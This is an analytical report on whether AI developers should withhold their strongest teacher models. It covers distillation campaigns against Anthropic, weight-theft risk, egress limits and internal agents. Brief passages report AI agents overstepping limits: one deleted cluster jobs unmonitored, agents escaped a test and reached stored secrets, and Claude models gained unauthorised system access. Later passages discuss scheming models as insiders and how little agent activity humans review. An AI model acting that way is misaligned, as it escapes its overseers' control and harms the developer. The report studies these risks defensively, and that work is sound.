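| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not stated |

The two Alibaba rows overlap in time, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The totals rose steeply after February, but better detection could account for part of the rise.

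Anthropic accused SenseTime, a seventh company, of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude. It also reported that MiniMax had set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records itself. It said Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without the customers' knowledge, passed off Claude's answers as their own and kept them for training. Some of those requests contained confidential company data and working passwords.

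These are a developer's statements about its competitors. Anthropic linked the February campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Three US security agencies supported the general charge in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list.

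Some dates in the advisory conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the US models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had released R1 in January. The two models could have helped with later versions, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, but not in the period the agencies give.

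DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters in June. China's Commerce Ministry, in a statement about Moonshot's Kimi K3, denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). After the September advisory, the ministry called the claims groundless, accused the US of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures, according to the Associated Press (2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance (The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*).

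The ministry has a point that the technique is ordinary, but the complaint is about taking another company's answers without permission, through false accounts.

### What the defences cost honest customers

One defence is to hide the reasoning. Customers now see only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which is less useful for training another model, but also for finding the step where an agent went wrong. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the conversation before the model's reasoning. Copiers make such edits to expose the reasoning, but developers also make them for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long history.

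Hidden reasoning can still leak. One of the accused companies sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different approach. Nearly all failed, but the company then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Account checks are another defence. Anthropic tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers abused those routes most. Students and very small companies may find it hardest to supply the paperwork. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them all together.

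Developers can also limit use or watch for suspicious amounts of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic. A start-up that runs coding agents day and night would look much the same. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded are probably hard to spot because real people wrote them for ordinary purposes.

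The agencies' most troubling recommendation is to subtly change the answers that suspected copiers get. Suppose that 100 accounts in 100,000 belong to copiers, and a detector catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 99 copiers and 999 honest customers. Customers who are blocked can complain, but those who are quietly given worse answers may never find out, and some of them may be relying on those answers for medical or engineering work. A developer would need a far more accurate detector for this measure to make sense.

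Strong safeguards can stop a company from copying a model's skills, but the company may just turn to a less protected model. Anthropic watched Zhipu try to copy Fable 5's skill at cyberattacks and give up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US developer's leading model, both of which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

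### How much of rivals' progress copying explains

US officials think copying explains much of foreign AI companies' progress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that it lets these companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development.

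Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) reaches a more moderate conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying can narrow this gap because it helps trailing companies much more than leading ones. Epoch AI guesses that it makes their computing go several times further, but not ten times. If it went four times further, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times.

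The evidence for that guess is patchy. On one mathematics benchmark, students of DeepSeek-R1 did as well as ordinary models trained with hundreds of times more computing or more, but on GPQA Diamond, the advanced science test, the saving was only several-fold. Results on a few benchmarks can flatter a copy, so Epoch AI also looked at broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its recipe. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI made them from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. (The mini models do noticeably worse on factual recall.)

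A lack of data probably isn't holding copiers back. By Epoch AI's estimate, DeepSeek trained its student models on only about 4 billion tokens of R1's text, while MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude, assuming 10,000 tokens per exchange. At the $25 per million tokens that Anthropic charges for Opus output, that would have cost at most $2.5 million. At the same length per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens. Those exchanges came after Epoch AI's analysis, so copying may matter more now than it did in April, though fifteen times the data will bring far less than fifteen times the benefit.

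Even with unlimited answers, a copier still has to build or obtain a good base model, and Epoch AI expects it will also need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. MiniMax and Zhipu's heavy spending on experiments would also be odd if they could get most of what they needed by asking Claude.

Kimi K3 is a useful test of the stronger claim. According to the advisory, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train it. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks at most. It probably had less, because US restrictions imposed on 12 June led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off worldwide for a time, as AsiaOne reports. Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers late in K3's training, but most of the work on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters must have come earlier. (It may have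 used answers from older Claude models for that.)

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to China's AI industry. The counts of exchanges establish that copying was widespread, but not how good the models would have been without it. For now, Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving is the more believable one, and a saving of that size would still matter to a company deciding what to serve.

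### How long a withheld teacher keeps its value

Keeping a teacher model secret loses its value once other people can download an equally good one. Epoch AI has measured how quickly this happens to commercially available models. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model had to have a strictly higher score. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

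This lag compares open models with released models, not with internal ones. To estimate how long a withheld teacher stays ahead, one has to add its lead over the models on sale:

time until an open model catches up = teacher's lead over released models + open models' lag behind released models

dprkay's estimate for Anthropic's internal models was a lead of about three weeks. Adding four to six months gives roughly five to seven months before anyone could download a model as good. If a company's internal model were six months ahead of everything on sale, the total would be ten months to a year.

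Those totals may be too short. Epoch AI measures an open model's lag from when the best released models move past a given score, not from when a model first reaches it. OpenAI released GPT-5, with an ECI score of 150.0, in August 2025. Gemini 3 Pro clearly passed it in November, and Kimi K2.6 passed it the following April. By Epoch's measure, K2.6 was about five months behind the frontier, although GPT-5 had been out for more than eight. Open models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, so the index probably overstates their ability. Rivals also can't query a withheld teacher model, so they would lose whatever help they get from copying it.

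Selling a good student model shortens the company's lead again, because competitors can start copying the model the day it is released. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

How long secrecy lasts also depends on who the developer is trying to stay ahead of. The four-month open-weight lag matters most for criminals and others who can only use models they can download. Other leading companies are much closer. Between February and April 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored between 155.3 and 159.4, so a teacher a few weeks ahead of its owner's products might have been barely ahead of a competitor's. The open-weight lag can also grow without any developer falling behind, if companies keep their best weights private, as Alibaba already does.

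Epoch AI's measurements stop before the release of Fable 5 and Kimi K3, so the lag of open models may be different now. Faster progress would widen the gap in ability even if the lag stayed at four months. A thief who stole the teacher would then gain more from it, though open models would catch up with it just as soon.

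## Comparing the risk to served weights and to weights kept inside

A company that sells only the student model keeps the teacher model's weights off its serving machines, but they remain on the machines that trained the teacher and on those that run it for staff, and a thief can steal them from there too. To judge whether withholding the teacher makes theft less likely, an assessor needs to know where its weights are, who can reach them and how fast data can leave those machines.

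### Drawing up an inventory

Each model needs its own inventory, because two models from the same company can be in different environments. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, lists five environments where a developer may have to protect weights: training, research on the trained model, internal deployment, the public programming interface, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model. A served teacher is normally in the first four and a withheld teacher in the first three. The assessor can record the same seven things for each environment.

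| Item | Questions to answer |
|---|---|
| Sites | Which data centres and offices hold a copy? |
| Cloud partners | Who owns the machines, and can the partner's staff reach them? |
| Machines | How many replicas are running, and does other software share their machines? |
| Stored checkpoints | Which copies from training, backups, fine-tuned versions and compressed versions still exist? |
| People | Who can read the weights, who can copy them, and who can only send prompts? |
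| Software | Which serving, training, testing and debugging programs touch the weights, and who can change them? |
| Egress | Which connections lead out, what is the cap on each, and who can raise it? |

Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which are easy to overlook. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. RAND lists targeting extra, less secure copies as a separate method of attack, because an attacker who obtains one can get around an otherwise thorough defence.

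Anthropic published part of such an inventory in its February 2026 risk report. Its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was available directly from the company and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Versions of Claude for national security work ran on two classified Amazon clouds, where Anthropic did not monitor their use. Its internal models did jobs such as producing training data, but none was more capable than Opus 4.6, so the company was already serving its strongest weights. It first reported the stronger Model 2 in August.

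The public inventory doesn't give the number of machines, checkpoints or people with access. A company has good reason to keep those figures from attackers, but an assessor working under a confidentiality agreement should ask for them.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

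| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, a log of who accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, approval by at least two people for sensitive code changes, two independent layers of defence |
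| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A layer counts as independent if it should still hold when all the others have failed.

RAND's urgent recommendations in 2024 included moving all copies of the weights to a limited number of controlled, monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. For SL3, RAND suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights, with a cap on the output. At most 50 could work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 could make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, would have to approve each full copy.

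Withholding the teacher makes the first recommendation easier to follow, because each new site serving it would need another full copy of its weights. Withholding helps less with the second, because mostly the same researchers need to study the teacher's internals whether or not the company sells access to it.

Serving also limits how secure a model can be. RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and its SL5 design keeps weights on an isolated network except for production use. A withheld teacher could in principle be isolated this way, but not if thousands of employees use it all day from ordinary office computers.

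The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, keeping the teacher's weights inside mainly protects them from criminals, competitors and less capable states. Some experts also insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

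### How well developers protected weights in 2026

Developers have at least accepted that they should secure their weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists weight security as a common element of the twelve companies' policies it covers. Their defences are harder to judge from outside. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which would be enough to defend against criminal syndicates and insiders but not states.

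That may be too generous about insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover them, but in its February report, Anthropic said its protections covered most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders. It excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. So Anthropic doesn't claim to be able to stop most of the staff who work most closely with an internal model.

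Anthropic also excluded state programmes that target it specifically and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. According to a security blogger's reading of the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic states that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers. Some security practices may be even weaker. *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, reports that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, which RAND's SL2 already rules out.

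Even so, the defences are substantial. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls. Its February 2026 list includes a second employee's approval for access to the weights, physical security keys for logging in, and a ban on running unapproved software on staff devices. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. The system should reject sensitive operations from outside approved networks, even if a thief has a valid login. The August report lists ten such controls, but Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell which have known weaknesses.

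SL5 has also come closer to being a practical engineering project. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. That month, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it doubited isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments with extreme security and run workloads in them to see how much productivity would fall. It planned to soon move some systems that run models into isolated environments. Most of the work went into the prototypes' software rather than the matching physical security, though the company added a separate goal for the physical security of its data centres.

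### How long the weights take to leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It uses the size of the weights as a defence:

time to steal a model = size of its weights ÷ speed at which data can leave

At one byte per parameter, the weights of a teacher with 10 trillion total parameters take up 10 terabytes, and those of a student with one trillion take up 1 terabyte. If the network limits outbound traffic to 100 megabits (12.5 megabytes) per second, copying out the teacher's weights would take about 9.3 days, and copying out the student's would take about 22 hours.

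A thief may not need to copy the weights in full. RAND advises developers to assume that attackers will take a four-bit version, since such versions still work well, and then to allow for further reductions in size. It suggests treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also treats compression as a reason to leave a wide margin.

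| What the thief has to move | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at one byte per parameter | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| Weights at four bits per parameter | 4.6 days | 11 hours |
| A tenth of the original size, RAND's safety margin | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Theft can also be faster when more sites hold the teacher. If ten sites each have a copy and their own 100-megabit limit, a thief who has broken into all of them can take a different tenth from each and have the full 10 terabytes in 22 hours. A company that serves its teacher from many sites would have to divide one limit among them to get the same protection as a single site.

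The delay only helps if the company discovers the theft before it is complete. In April 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several of Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been reachable for about two weeks. The contractors never reached the weights, and Anthropic presumably watches its weight storage more closely than a contractor's platform. But if a theft of weights went unnoticed for two weeks, that would be more than enough time to move 10 terabytes at 100 megabits a second.

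### Why an internal model can have a tighter limit

A limit on outgoing data has to be high enough to let the model's answers through. In Epoch AI's example, one busy rack running Kimi K2.6 produced about 667,000 output tokens a second. At four bytes per token, that is about 21 megabits a second, so five such racks would exceed a 100-megabit limit. A company with hundreds of busy racks would need to send out gigabits a second.

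Employees who read answers need far less bandwidth. RAND estimates that a researcher can't read more than about 100 bits a second. A thousand employees reading without a break would need 0.1 megabits a second, a thousandth of the limit in the example. At that speed, copying out the 10-terabyte teacher model would take 25 years, or two and a half years with RAND's tenfold margin.

This would also fit within the hardware limit that RAND suggests for SL4, which is about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For the teacher, the limit is 500 gigabytes a year, and the thousand constant readers would use about 394. With the tenfold margin, the limit drops to 50 gigabytes, which still allows each reader about three hours of reading a day. The busy rack would reach the 500-gigabyte limit in just over two days.

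RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. Both groups could be right about the disruption, but for different models, because a limit that would make a public service unusable might go unnoticed by a research team.

The limit has to be looser if the internal model does more than answer employees' questions. AI agents can write much more than people can read, although their work doesn't count against the limit while it stays inside the protected network. Training students can use far more:

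- Text: a distillation set of seven billion tokens, roughly the size estimated for DeepSeek's, would take up about 28 gigabytes. That is under 0.3% of the size of the teacher.
- Scores for the student's own text: at two bytes per token, scoring ten billion tokens would send out 20 gigabytes.
- Probabilities: keeping the 20 most likely tokens at each position, at about five bytes each, would take 100 terabytes for a trillion tokens of training text. That is ten times the size of the teacher.

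A company that wants a tight limit can therefore send out text or scores, but it would have to train the student inside the protected network to match the teacher's probabilities on that scale.

A developer could even let customers benefit from a model whose output is very tightly limited. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes having the strongest model answer only short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which then writes the full reply. If the strongest model sent ten yes-or-no answers per request, its output for a million requests would total only 1.25 megabytes. Customers would get some of the strongest model's ability, while very little data would leave the machines that hold its weights. The developer would have to test how much of that ability gets through, and those machines would still need all the other defences.

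A thief who controls a server might also try to hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking answers. Checking that the answers are what the model should have produced can help, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining these checks with egress limits. It also suggests allowing a message to leave only in reply to one that came in, so that a compromised server can't start sending data on its own. These measures don't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so RAND's higher levels include searches for unauthorised devices.

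### Putting the two risks together

Suppose that theft of the teacher would cause 100 units of harm and theft of the student would cause 30. Suppose also that using a model internally carries a 4% chance of theft each year, and serving it carries an 8% chance. These numbers are invented, because no company has published real ones.

If the company serves the teacher, thieves can use both routes:

(4% + 8%) × 100 = 12

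If it keeps the teacher inside and serves the student, the expected loss is

4% × 100 + 8% × 30 = 4 + 2.4 = 6.4

Withholding the teacher nearly halves the expected loss if the internal risk stays at 4%. That risk exists even if the company serves the teacher, because the company uses it internally in both cases. The comparison therefore depends on whether withholding raises the internal risk. If withholding raised it to 9.6%, the expected loss would be 12, the same as from serving the teacher, and above 9.6% serving would be safer.

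The same calculation works for other numbers:

largest rise in internal risk that withholding can bear = serving risk × (1 − student's value ÷ teacher's value)

| Student's value (teacher = 100) | Yearly risk from serving | Internal risk above which withholding is worse |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8% | 9.6% |
| 60 | 8% | 7.2% |
| 90 | 8% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 2% | 5.4% |
| 90 | 2% | 4.2% |

Withholding the teacher brings little benefit when the student is nearly as valuable to a thief or when the serving machines are well protected, so a small rise in internal risk can outweigh that benefit. If the serving risk is only 2%, and the student is worth 90 and the teacher 100, a rise in internal risk of just over 0.2 percentage points makes withholding the worse choice.

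The simple version slightly overstates the case for withholding. It leaves out the chance that someone steals the student from inside the company, which would add 1.2 at the same 4% risk and lower the first threshold from 9.6% to 8.4%. It also treats the two routes as separate. If one administrator's account gives access to both the serving and research networks, taking the teacher off the serving machines removes less than the full eight points.

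If the company releases the teacher after six weeks, it saves about 0.65 instead of the 5.6 it would save over a full year.

### Research clusters are harder to lock down

Withholding the teacher would raise internal risk if it kept the weights in a less secure place for longer, or gave more people and programs a reason to access them. The obvious concern is research clusters, the groups of machines where staff train and study models.

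A production service can be limited to taking in text and returning text. But researchers want to run new code on the weights, change them and look at what happens inside the model. RAND warns that even a function that reads a single weight is dangerous, because someone can call it repeatedly until they have copied the whole model. It also says that many existing workflows, including popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), don't meet its SL3 requirements because they give full access to the weights.

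RAND offers ways around this. For fine-tuning, researchers could use two restricted functions that run the model forwards and pass corrections back, without letting them read the weights. For more flexible work, they could run any code in a protected environment that limits how much they take out. One version gives up to 50 approved researchers a gigabyte of output each per month. A single dishonest researcher would need more than 800 years to take the 10-terabyte teacher. All 50 together would need almost 17 years, or 20 months for the 1-terabyte student. But if all 50 used their full quotas, they would take out 600 gigabytes a year, equal to 6% of the teacher, so a company that wanted to stay under RAND's suggested total of 1% could approve only eight researchers.

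Recent incidents give some reason to worry about the research side. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes how an employee's unmonitored AI agent led to the deletion of many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out from the missing jobs rather than from monitoring. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. At OpenAI, agents that broke out of a test reached the company's systems and hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

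Test environments can be weak too, especially when another company runs them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's misconfigured test environment had left them connected to the internet (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*). The companies have not reported any weights leaving their systems in these incidents. But the incidents show that people can misconfigure research systems or leave them unmonitored, and thieves look for such weaknesses.

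However, production may be no safer. The August report warns that the company becomes easier to attack as it adds computing from more providers, some with less mature security than others. A withheld teacher avoids some of those providers if the company keeps it on its own machines or on a few carefully chosen ones. This advantage disappears if staff use grows until the company has to run the teacher wherever it can find spare chips.

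Researchers would study the teacher on the same clusters if it were served, so withholding it doesn't by itself move it somewhere less secure. The risk rises if the teacher becomes permanent infrastructure. Writing training data, scoring student models' text, and running the company's coding tools each require a separate connection to it. Each connection adds software that can reach the model and gives staff a reason to keep an old checkpoint they would otherwise have deleted. An assessor should therefore update the inventory regularly instead of relying on the one from when the company decided to withhold the model.

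### People with legitimate access

Employees and contractors can get past defences that would stop an outsider. RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a major source of risk, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at SL2, a security level that isn't designed to stop them.

The problem gained new publicity in October 2026, when US authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in a conference room, and the company dismissed him (Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room*). A court ordered him detained, and prosecutors disclosed that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, according to The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026). The charge is still an allegation. Researchers interviewed by DiMolfetta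 and Croxton took the case as evidence that AI companies need tighter controls on what staff can access.

The device could have recorded conversations, but it couldn't have copied terabytes of weights. An intrusion in 2023 was similarly limited. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages and obtained private information about its technology. Knowledge of how to train a strong model can be as useful to a competitor as the model itself. Withholding the teacher's weights does little to protect this knowledge because, as RAND points out in a later study, it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and companies can't centralise it as they can weights.

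The public record of stolen or leaked weights suggests more risk from copies held by outsiders. RAND mentions one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had given its weights to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer. These leaks support the general advice to limit who gets a copy, but they aren't good evidence about today's commercial services, which don't give customers the weights.

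Two leaks are far too few to estimate a yearly rate, and the lack of other known leaks isn't very reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of operations they know of by the best-resourced states never become public. Most campaigns by such attackers also run for years before anyone discovers them.

Thousands of employees can send prompts to a withheld teacher without adding much to the risk of insider theft, as long as they use the same kind of narrow interface as customers. The risk comes mainly from people who can copy the weights, change the code that protects them or approve someone else's request to do so. A company that withholds its teacher could shrink this group, for example by dropping access for the engineers who would have maintained the public service. It could also let the group grow if it mistakenly assumes that a model without customers needs fewer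 restrictions.

RAND's suggested measures against insider threats include background checks for all staff, screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems, and training employees to report worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of stealing data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Requiring a second employee's approval forces a lone thief to deceive or recruit someone else. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive, central records of its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by both people and AI systems.

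These measures also protect served models. They matter more for a withheld teacher because insiders account for a larger share of the risk when customers and cloud partners no longer pose one.

### Whether secrecy makes the teacher a bigger target

Withholding the teacher can also make it more attractive to steal. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney call internal models prime targets for theft, misuse and sabotage, because these models may be well ahead of public ones in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. They think the industry's security is probably insufficient against sophisticated attackers, including states.

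A more specific reason, given in the August report, is that stealing a model's weights becomes more attractive as developers make it harder to copy the model through its answers. Withholding is the extreme case, because a competitor can't query a withheld teacher at all and has to steal its weights or do without. A competitor that can already train on a served teacher's answers would gain less from stealing its weights.

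Suppose that in the worked example, theft of the withheld teacher would cause harm of 150 instead of 100, because nobody outside has had a chance to copy it or prepare for what it can do. At the original 4% internal risk, withholding still has the lower expected loss, at 8.4. But the threshold for internal risk falls from 9.6% to 6.4%, and determined attackers may be raising the risk towards it.

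A company could try to avoid this by keeping the teacher's existence secret. That is difficult when many employees use the model every day, and harder when the company mentions it in a public report, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Total secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking how well the company protects the model. A state that assumes every leading developer has a stronger model inside would probably try to break in anyway.

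How much harder attackers try to steal the teacher model's weights because they are withheld depends on the attacker. Criminals can often make do with an open model, but a government that wants the best model has no substitute. This weakens the argument for withholding as a protection against governments, which developers admit they can't yet stop, unless the company takes advantage of the teacher having no customers and isolates it properly.

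### Tampering with the teacher

Someone with access to the teacher might change it instead of copying it. They could poison its training data, alter its weights or give it a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. Students can inherit the fault, so one attack could affect everything the company sells.

Egress limits don't help against tampering, because the attacker is putting something in. RAND's security levels also focus on theft, although many of the same controls make tampering harder. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* makes a similar point about poisoned data and secret loyalties. Restricting who can change sensitive code works against both thieves and saboteurs.

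In the example's invented numbers, a 1% yearly chance of tampering that did 200 units of harm, including harm through the students, would add 2 units to the expected loss. The increase would be the same if the company sold the teacher and still trained the same students from it. Tampering is therefore a reason against withholding the teacher only if withholding makes the teacher easier to change or its faults harder to find.

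Outsiders could quite plausibly miss a hidden trait in a withheld teacher. Customers and independent researchers complain when a served model behaves strangely, but they can test a withheld teacher only through its students. A hidden trait may appear only in rare conditions, and people who find one may have no way to trace it back to a model they can't use.

RAND recommends keeping a protected reference copy of the software that guards the weights and frequently comparing the working copies with it. A company could do the same with the weights to detect changes made after training. This wouldn't detect the effects of poisoned training data, because the reference copy would contain the same fault.

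According to Anthropic's October update, the company has built a prototype that verifies whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, and it now attaches digital signatures to all its internal token traffic. The signatures have already revealed one very rare and harmless error. If the company uses them on the training data that the teacher produces for the students, an attacker would find it harder to swap in text from an altered model. A fault already in the approved teacher would pass the check, so the company would still have to test the teacher as thoroughly as a model it was about to sell.

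## When AI agents inside the company run on the strongest model

Companies increasingly run their strongest models as agents. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. This can go on for hours without a person reading any of it. A company that uses a withheld teacher this way has to guard against harm from the teacher's actions as well as theft of its weights.

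How much damage an agent can do depends largely on which account and machine it uses to run commands. If it uses an engineer's login, it can reach whatever the engineer can. An agent that runs experiments may be able to start jobs on a research cluster, edit the data that a student model learns from, or delete checkpoints. It can't automatically copy its own weights, because they are stored on the machines that generate its text, and its commands usually run on other machines. It would first need a way to reach the machines that hold the weights.

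### How much of the work agents do

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) points out that this is a share of code, not of people. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher share. Neither figure shows who decided what to write or how hard it was to write, and a routine test counts as much as a new training method.

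Anthropic's research has sped up by much less than those percentages might suggest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. That is compatible with Claude writing most of the code, because if researchers spend half their time writing code, even instant code would only double their speed.

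Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tries to measure research work directly. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 broad and narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works alone. At AL4, the AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

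By this method, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did none of the measured work entirely alone, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

The direction of the change is more believable than the exact figures. A Claude model rated the work of other Claude models, so it may have missed the same mistakes they did. The jump from 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change, because a task that barely crosses from collaborating to leading counts in full. Work that leaves no written record is also hard to sample.

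Agents also seem to be getting better at deciding what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an experiment that tested Claude's judgement about the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made comparable claims in September, announcing that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed about three-quarters of complex coding tasks related to running models. OpenAI says people still set its research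 priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

These agents do too much for people to read it all. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. A real-time monitor blocked about 0.002% of them, or roughly 20,000. A second system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person reviews the 50 with the highest priority. People therefore see about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and software has to sort the rest.

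### Whether to treat agents as insiders

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, has argued since 2025 that internal agents need controls of their own. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues gave three reasons why a model may be more dangerous inside the company than outside. It may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and the company may use it to build later models. They worried most about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. A scheming model that automated AI research could gain access and computing power without anyone noticing.

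*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo, turns this into a security argument. US agencies define an insider as someone who has authorised access to something valuable and does harm with it, on purpose or by accident. The paper argues that AI models now meet both conditions and may also hide what they do. It adds that existing insider programmes overlook models because the rules refer to people, and concludes that organisations should test, monitor and restrict models much as they do staff with security clearance.

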